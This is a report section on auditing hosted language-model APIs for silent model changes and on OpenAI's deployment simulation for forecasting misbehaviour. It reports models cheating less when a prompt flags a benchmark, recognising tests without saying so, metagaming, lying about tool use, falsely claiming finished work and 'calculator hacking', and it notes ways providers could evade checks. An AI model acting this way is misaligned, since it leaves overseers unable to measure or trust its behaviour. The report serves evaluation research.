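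This version of k misses some differences between models, however much data is collected. Suppose one model writes "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while another writes "yes no" half the time and "no yes" the other half. At each position both models write "yes" half the time, so M is zero even though they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a zero does not prove the models are equal, but they found this version more useful in practice than measures that detect such differences, which need far more data.

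The test used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power was 77.4% against quantized copies and copies with a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. After 42 steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

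### A survey of hosted Llama models

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, or hosted versions, of four Llama models at nine companies. They accepted a match with Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and 11 endpoints matched neither. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of its Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers also varied less than the reference answers, which might be due to quantization or to a sampling setting that differed from the one requested, with the weights unchanged.

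Passing also did not prove that a model was unmodified. Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed using quantization, and only one other host had disclosed a change affecting its answers. The test may have missed the effect of quantization, or the disclosure may not have covered the endpoints tested. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.

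Prompts about code and general instructions exposed more failures than the Wikipedia prompts did, so a host can pass on one kind of task and fail on another.

### Ranking an answer against a trusted copy

A tester who can run the open-weight model locally can get more out of each paid request. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once and to a trusted local copy 100 times. The test then has four steps:

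1. For every answer, the trusted copy ranks all possible tokens at each position, from most to least probable. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains. A high score means unusual wording for this model.
2. For each prompt, the tester calculates the share of the local answers that score lower than the API's answer, and breaks ties at random. This share, r, lies between 0 and 1.
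3. If the API serves the same model, every value of r is equally likely. If it serves another model, the values tend to bunch together.
4. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the bunching. With the n values sorted from lowest to highest, its statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

With four prompts, the evenly spread values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give about 0.02. The values 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61, which is high enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

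A host might send only some requests to a cheaper model, so Zhu and colleagues varied that share from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power across those shares. A perfect test would score 1, and a test that flags substitution no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

| Change to the served model | Rank test | Gao and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreaking system prompt (six cases) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
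| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Both methods easily detected a hidden prompt meant to remove a model's restraints. However, the rank test flagged the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral no more often than its false-alarm rate.

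The rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials on the live service hosted by Nebius and in 99% on the one hosted by Novita. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on another type of chip in their own laboratory, the test flagged it in 9% of trials, so hardware alone is unlikely to explain the results for the two hosts.

A trivial difference in output can mislead a test, as happened with a third host. Zhu and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' measure character by character, and it flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service in every trial. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the measure flagged the service in 21% of trials. The rank test had flagged it in only 19% of trials before the space was restored.

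The rank test needs a genuine local copy, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could use it on their closed models.

### How log probabilities reveal one step of fine-tuning

Some APIs return log probabilities (logprobs), the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to compare an endpoint with its own past. They send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output. The API returns logprobs for between five and 20 candidate tokens. After repeating the request, they average the readings for each token and calculate

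S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and m is the number of different tokens in the lists. If a token is missing from one reply, they give it the lowest value in that reply. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

Logprobs fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the combination of requests affects how it rounds the numbers. Successive requests may also go to different chips. A check for identical values would therefore constantly raise false alarms.

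Averaging repeated readings solves much of this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token's logprob has an average of −2.30 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and that one step of fine-tuning moves the average to −2.33. A single reading could not reveal the shift, but the difference between two averages of ten readings has a standard error of 0.009, so a shift of 0.03 is easy to detect. The other tokens in the list provide further evidence.

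Detecting the change would be much harder for a tester who saw only the chosen token. In the same example, the token's probability falls from 10.0% to 9.7%. By the formula used earlier for regressions, the tester would need about 160,000 answers from each version to detect that drop by counting tokens.

The prompt can be unrelated to the change. Ordinary fine-tuning slightly alters all of a model's weights, so it also affects the model's response to the prompt "x".

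### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that produces 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights or adding random noise. The changes range from barely perceptible to severe. Fine-tuning runs from one step to 512, with one example conversation per step. They applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

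Each method's score is how often a pair of samples from different versions gave a higher statistic than a pair from the same version. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Score | Tokens per test | Cost of one sample an hour for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 220,000 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | 49,000 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 48 | $0.14 |

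Logprobs have an enormous advantage in cost, but their advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is less certain because the margins of error of the two overall scores overlap. Logprobs were clearly better at detecting the smallest changes. They revealed the removal of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra questions revealed a change only when one in 16 was removed, and Gao and colleagues' test only when half were.

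LoRA was hard for all the methods to detect. It is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. After one training step, a LoRA version of the smallest model was about 3,000 times closer to the original than an ordinary fine-tuned version was.

The benchmark included other users' requests as a source of noise, but it ran on a single type of chip. A commercial service that moves requests between several types of chips would have noisier logprobs, so the smallest detectable change would probably be larger.

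### Changes on 189 live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Only three of the changes were on closed models, but the sample contained many more open-weight endpoints. After adjusting for monitoring time, open-weight endpoints changed about four times as often as closed ones, at roughly 1.1 changes per endpoint a year.

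They had no independent confirmation of these changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. One suspected change was probably only in how the service displayed tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same.

The live survey was also much less sensitive than the benchmark. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms per endpoint each year. To avoid this, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a typical factor of 2.7. One step of fine-tuning would almost certainly change them by less.

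Detecting no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints therefore rules out large changes but not small ones. One of these endpoints was the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 system fingerprints in two months of 2026. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that most new fingerprints came from changes to servers rather than to the model.

The method's main limitation is access. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models through that gateway, which makes each test more expensive. The method can also miss changes that appear only after the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

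### Recomputing saved answers from the weights

Someone who holds the model's weights can check answers the service has already given. This could be the developer, an auditor with access or, for an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power. The checker feeds the saved prompt and answer into a trusted copy of the model and reads off the probability it gives to each token in the answer. This is faster than generating the answer again because the copy can process all the tokens at once.

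The checker cannot demand an exact match, since rounding varies between servers. At temperature zero, where the software should always choose the most likely token, a checker can allow for near ties. If the trusted copy gives its most likely token a probability of 0.41 and the returned token 0.40, rounding could have reversed their order, but it could not have done so if the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.02. At higher temperatures, an unlikely token may have been sampled by chance, so the checker must look at the pattern over many tokens, or get the random seed from the host and repeat the sampling.

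Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that on a single chip, the variation in results comes from the changing number of requests the server handles together. Chauvin and colleagues report that He's team proposed software whose results do not depend on that number. If a host and a checker both used such software on the same kind of chip, they could compare results much more strictly.

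TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) instead uses locality-sensitive hashing. Unlike an ordinary hash, this kind tends to stay the same or similar for similar inputs, so small rounding differences may not break the match. Proving which model produced an answer takes far fewer resources with TOPLOC, but the provider has to cooperate.

Recomputation suits the 14:00 question well because it examines the answer given at 14:00 rather than the response to a later test request. It can also find faults that affect few users. Suppose 0.8% of saved answers came from the wrong configuration and the check detects 90% of those. An auditor who recomputes 415 randomly chosen answers then has a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the check must almost never reject a genuine answer, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about four alarms in 415 genuine answers.

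A check that tolerates enough rounding difference to accept every type of chip a host uses may also accept a lightly compressed copy of the model. The checker also needs everything that went into the request, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, because a missing line would make a genuine answer look suspicious. A match gives no information about a safeguard classifier that should have blocked the answer.

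### How reliable output tests are

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, evaluated ways to detect model substitution from outside, assuming that the provider may be trying to hide it. They concluded that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". They report that tests on text need many requests and still miss subtle substitutions, and that random variation in inference defeats methods that use logprobs.

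The results for 8-bit models support the first part of this conclusion. The second part appears to conflict with Chauvin and colleagues' results, but the tasks differ. Chauvin and colleagues compare an endpoint with its own past, so most peculiarities of its hardware affect both samples. An auditor checking whether a new host serves the genuine model has no past sample from that host, so they must compare its outputs with those of a copy of the model on other hardware. A difference in chips can then look like a difference in models. Logprob tracking therefore detects changes to an endpoint well, but it does not show that the endpoint served the right model to begin with.

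A provider who knows which requests are tests can defeat any of these methods by treating those requests differently. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts to make their tests harder to recognise, but they have not tried the method against a provider who knows how it works. Output tests are therefore stronger evidence about accidents and undisclosed maintenance than about deliberate deception.

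### From "no change detected" to "still safe"

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of services that resell access to well-known models, used Gao and colleagues' test. It notes that a pass does not certify that the service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers sampled. A pass is even weaker evidence that an earlier safety result still applies.

A pass is stronger evidence when the test has more power. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a host has switched to a compressed copy. If a test with 77% power and a 5% false-alarm rate finds nothing, the auditor's estimate should fall to 2.6%. If the power is 5%, as it was for the rank test on two of the 8-bit models, a pass leaves the estimate at 10%.

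The auditor also needs a link between the size of a change and its effect on safety. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new configurations give to any set of answers to the safety test's requests. Harmful answers are one such set, so their rate h satisfies

|h(new) − h(old)| ≤ ε.

If an auditor could show that ε was at most 0.5%, a refusal rate of 98% could have fallen no lower than 97.5%. None of these tests provides such a bound. Their results show only whether a difference was detected, and some real differences leave the test statistics at zero. For rare harms, ε would have to be much smaller, because the rate of harmful answers could rise from one in 100,000 requests to one in 1,000 with an ε of only 0.1%.

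The test requests must also pass through the layers that make the system safe. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons has no effect on the reply to "x", so a provider could switch it off without changing any logprobs. An API test also does not cover a separate app, so xAI's API could have passed every test in May 2025 while Grok's replies on X used the altered system prompt.

Finally, a configuration can stay the same while its users change. If somebody publishes a new way to get round a model's refusals, the old refusal rate no longer applies to the requests the model receives. An auditor who detects no change therefore needs four things to conclude that the system is still safe: a valid earlier safety result, a test sensitive to any change that would matter, coverage of every relevant layer and user group, and evidence that the requests still resemble those in the original test.

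### From "changed" to "less safe"

A test can detect that a model has changed without showing whether the change is harmful. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and, separately, on harmful question-and-answer pairs. Their test detected both kinds of fine-tuning within the first pass through the training examples. It would give the same result whether a provider trained a model to refuse dangerous requests more often or removed its refusals.

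The size of the change is only a rough guide to its effects. When Gao and colleagues compared hosted versions of Llama on coding problems, their measure of the difference between versions accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. Some pairs of versions wrote very different answers but were almost equally accurate, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways. Nobody has established even a loose relationship like this for refusals.

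To show that a changed system is less safe, a tester has to run the safety test again and compare the results. With the error rates used earlier, detecting a fall in refusals from 98% to 95% takes about 590 harmful requests to each configuration. The old configuration may no longer be available when the test is repeated, so the tester should save its answers on the day of the original test, along with the settings and the grading rules.

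Chauvin and colleagues suggest using cheap, frequent monitoring to trigger more thorough investigations. A thorough safety investigation needs harmful requests, and *Real Money, Fake Models* included two standard sets, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. But its equality test can only detect that the answers differ, so someone still has to grade them to find out whether the service refuses less often than the official model.

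## Forecasting behaviour before release and checking it afterwards: OpenAI's deployment simulation

A model may fail more often in use than it did in testing, even if the service is proven to run exactly the tested model. Users send requests that the test did not contain, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI has tried to deal with both problems by using an unreleased model to replay real conversations, forecasting how often the model will misbehave, and measuring the same misbehaviour after release.

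### Why an unchanged model can behave differently in use

Suppose requests fall into several types. Type i makes up a share wᵢ of all requests, and the model fails on a fraction hᵢ of them. The overall failure rate is

h = Σ wᵢhᵢ.

If a model fails on 20% of skilled attempts to get round its refusals and on 0.01% of ordinary requests, and one request in 1,000 is a skilled attempt, its overall failure rate is 0.03%. If skilled attempts become twice as common, the rate rises to 0.05%, even though the model hasn't changed. A test made up of skilled attempts can measure the 20% accurately, but it can't measure the overall rate.

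Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can also make test results differ from behaviour in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was given a task that offered a chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task.

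Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. All six did better in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test checked whether agents respected warnings, the real cases came from Codex records, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

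The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as an attack. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that only telling the agent about the evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. This is compatible with peralice's result, since a line about measuring "agent behaviour" also hints at the purpose. The comparison with real use is less certain than the experiment, because the researchers could only approximately match test cases to real ones.

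### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers can measure a model's test awareness by showing it a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. All the models classified transcripts as tests too often.

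Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar detector in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the main paper on deployment simulation. They had GPT-5.2 judge its own transcripts from real use, simulated use and traditional tests. Two other monitors checked the model's reasoning, one for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation and the other for metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or score the answer.

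| Source of the transcripts | Detector says "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

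Across the traditional tests, the detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Recognising such signs when asked is easy and does not show that the model thought about them while working. On AIME, for example, the detector was almost always right, but metagaming appeared in only 1.46% of the reasoning.

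The close match between real and simulated use is unsurprising, since the users' messages are real in both. It is good evidence that replaying conversations removes the most obvious signs of a test, but weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations and might notice that it did not write the earlier answers. Similar averages could also hide differences in the few conversations where the model misbehaves.

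Models can recognise tests far more often than they say so in their reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report likewise says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

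The problem seems to be growing. According to Infobae, OpenAI wrote in *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI added that this can make estimates of misbehaviour too high or too low. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

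### The five steps of a deployment simulation

Let X be the candidate for release and Y a model already in use. Williams and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with Y. For each message they keep the conversation up to that point, called the prefix, and delete everything after it.
2. X writes the next answer to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
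3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet catalogued.
4. The researchers fix a list of categories and a grader for each one. A grader is a model with instructions for recognising that kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the rates.

For a given category, r(X→Y) is the share of flagged answers when X continues conversations taken from Y. The arrow points from the model that answers to the source of the conversations. r(X) is the rate in real use after X's release. The method assumes that

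r(X→Y) ≈ r(X),

and the fifth step checks the assumption. The simulation covers only one answer per conversation, so it misses anything that depends on how the user and the new model respond to each other over several turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The forecast for hateful content from GPT-5.4 shows how this works. In real use, the grader had flagged 17.9 in every 100,000 answers from the previous model, GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.4 continued conversations with GPT-5.2, the grader flagged 25.1 in 100,000, so

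r(5.4→5.2) = 25.1 per 100,000.

To forecast the direction of change, the researchers compare a simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.2, which cancels some of the errors that affect both. The simulated rate of hateful answers was 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and about 25 for the new model, so they predicted a rise. The rate after release was 39.0, so they had the direction right, but the true rate was 1.55 times the forecast. Anyone who had expected GPT-5.2's actual rate to continue would have been off by a factor of 2.18. In a service that gives ten million answers a day, the forecast implies about 2,500 hateful answers a day, and the observed rate about 3,900.

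### What the researchers fixed in advance

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of its 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven concern disallowed or unsafe content, and the other nine include inventing facts, lying about the use of tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. The analyses of the first three models are retrospective.

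The researchers preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 by filing the predictions and planned analysis in a public registry on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the release, but their measurement window began seven days after release, on 12 March, which puts the release on 5 March. Time zones may explain the difference.

After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team therefore made the main forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but made some of them after release. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls them "pre-registered" and does not mention the update. The registry records when the team filed each version, but only OpenAI can confirm when anyone first saw the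 data.

The team compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. The previous-rate method predicts that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the last model. Challenging Prompts uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI relies on it for system cards and launch decisions, but it covers only nine of the content categories.

### How good the forecasts were

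For changes of at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts baseline. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine are retrospective. Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremist content, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

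The forecast rates also correlate with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of category and release, and OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, however, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the outcomes is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

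The preregistered test gave a similar result. It scores a forecast p by how surprising it makes the outcome. If the grader flags K of N answers, the score is

L(p) = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)],

and a lower score is better. The simulation did better than the previous-rate method in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, with p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better overall. In other words, if the two methods were equally good, results at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

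This does not show that the methods are equally good, because a few common kinds of misbehaviour dominate the average. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have done better on average.

The results also depended on corrections the team made after seeing the outcomes. One fixed a copying error that had favoured the simulation by putting GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Another strengthened the Challenging Prompts baseline. The simulation still beat that baseline after these corrections (p = 0.047, compared with 0.13 for the forecasts filed in March), but Williams and colleagues write that this should not count as confirmation. To their credit, they publish all three versions.

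The simulation had smaller errors than the previous-rate method in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change, and sees only the forecast changes. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the forecast direction in five of these. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation forecast a large fall and the rate rose. This is the more dangerous kind of error, because it could lead a developer to think a problem had gone away.

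### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Chance cannot explain the error, because in 200,000 answers, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, the forecast rate would produce three or four cases and the actual rate about 70.

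To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. This divides the error into two parts:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)].

The first factor on the right compares the simulation with real use when the conversations come from the same model, so it reflects flaws in the simulated environment. The second factor reflects the difference between old and new conversations. The two can cancel. If the simulated environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast is correct by luck.

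Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the real service, and they say they have since fixed it. Their explanation is plausible, especially for a behaviour that depends on a tool, but only forecasts for a later model can show whether the fix worked.

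The team also reports that its automated audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the team. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. The team concludes that no new type occurred in as many as 0.00286% of answers, or about one in 35,000. This assumes that there were at most ten new types and that the audit never misses a type that appears at least ten times, though nobody has shown that the audit is that reliable.

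### Variation within a single release

The finding with the widest consequences for safety testing is that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week during the life of one model than they did between that model and the next. This held for the typical category of misbehaviour, but in the categories that varied most, the differences between models were larger.

A figure from one safety test may therefore be right for the week of the test and badly wrong two months later. There are at least three possible causes:

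- OpenAI changed the system prompt or made other adjustments during each deployment. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these changes confound the comparison. In that case the configuration changed, and a release record would show when.
- Users changed. School terms, news events or a newly popular jailbreak can alter the mix of requests.
- Some of the variation may be chance. If the weekly figures for GPT-5.2 came from the study's 200,000 conversations, which span about seven weeks, each week had fewer than 30,000. Misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would then produce about three cases a week, and a jump from two to four would mean nothing.

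OpenAI could tell these apart by replaying one fixed set of conversations under each version of the system prompt. Any difference beyond noise would come from the prompt. The paper reports no such experiment. It suggests drawing prefixes from the most recent traffic, which would help with changes in users but not with a prompt that OpenAI edits after release.

Repeating the fifth step throughout a model's life would better show whether a property still held. That step measures the answers users received, so it includes the effects of routing, filters and prompts. The published check covers only the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. Even a continuous check would give only rates over a period, so an investigator would still need a conversation's log to establish what happened in it.

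### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because an agent may call tools hundreds of times and the files and websites it used have often changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. The tool simulator could consult four things:

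- the original session, so that an identical command got an identical result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no network
- a database of real tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

Another model then saw the real and the simulated ending of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Rates of misbehaviour in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions were also close to those in real ones. GPT-5.5 was forecast to behave worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release.

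The judge in the realism test was based on GPT-5.4, so the result shows only that a model of that generation could not tell simulated sessions from real ones. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned in December that models can recognise simulations built from real conversations if the tool responses are inconsistent. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and simulated tools may be less convincing for other sessions.

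### Forecasts by outsiders

Only the company that runs a service has its recent conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three later models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

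That is good enough to suggest which problems deserve a closer look, but not to certify how often they occur. In a companion post, OpenAI writes that the predictions are least accurate where current use has moved furthest from WildChat, particularly for technical and agentic misbehaviour. The WildChat conversations came from ChatGPT users, so they may also predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models.

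Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which the graders need for some categories. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences between the API and the chatbot for GPT-4o, so an outsider who replays the chats through an API may not be testing the same configuration as the chatbot.

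### Missing conversations and fallible graders

OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT are also limited by their data, which come only from users who allow OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models. The data exclude Temporary Chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and any conversation with an attached file. There are good privacy reasons for some of these exclusions. But people with something to hide may well prefer Temporary Chats, and business customers rely on the API, so a low forecast rate is not evidence about either group.

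The graders are another source of error. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer, both in the simulations and in real use. If it misses 40% of fabricated facts in both, the forecast and the outcome are both 40% too low but can still agree perfectly. Agreement therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use, but it doesn't show that the measured rates are accurate.

False alarms matter most for rare categories. In real use, the self-harm grader flagged 3.7 answers per 100,000. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 27,000, false alarms would account for that entire rate. Williams and colleagues say they used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect.

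Some graders also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. For example, an answer counts as a fabricated fact if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the claim was untrue. If the model stopped writing down such signs, it would appear to have improved even if its answers were no more accurate. This is a real risk because the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

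### The rule of three and rare failures

Replaying more conversations reduces chance error, but it cannot give much assurance about very rare failures. As with Srivastava's clean trials, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate p after n independent cases without a failure comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

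p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the upper limit is 3 in 100,000, so a tester cannot rule out a failure rate of about that size. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 300 failures daily. To lower the limit to one in ten million, a tester would need 30 million conversations without a failure.

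OpenAI says its method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no instances. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

If the grader catches only a share s of failures, the limit is higher still, at 3/(sn), so it doubles when the grader catches half. The rule also applies only to the kinds of conversation in the sample. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can send it a thousand times in an afternoon, regardless of the previous month's failure rate.

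A tester can set a tighter upper limit on the failure rate by sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely and correcting for this afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest this but have not yet done it. Suppose 1% of conversations concern dangerous topics and the failure can occur only in those. If the tester finds no failures in 100,000 of those conversations, the upper limit for all traffic is 0.01 × 3/100,000, or three in ten million, which is 100 times lower than for a random sample of the same size. The gain disappears if the failure can also occur in the other 99%, and checking that with a random sample would again take millions of conversations.

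## Reconstructing what a system did from its logs: two OpenAI agent incidents in 2026

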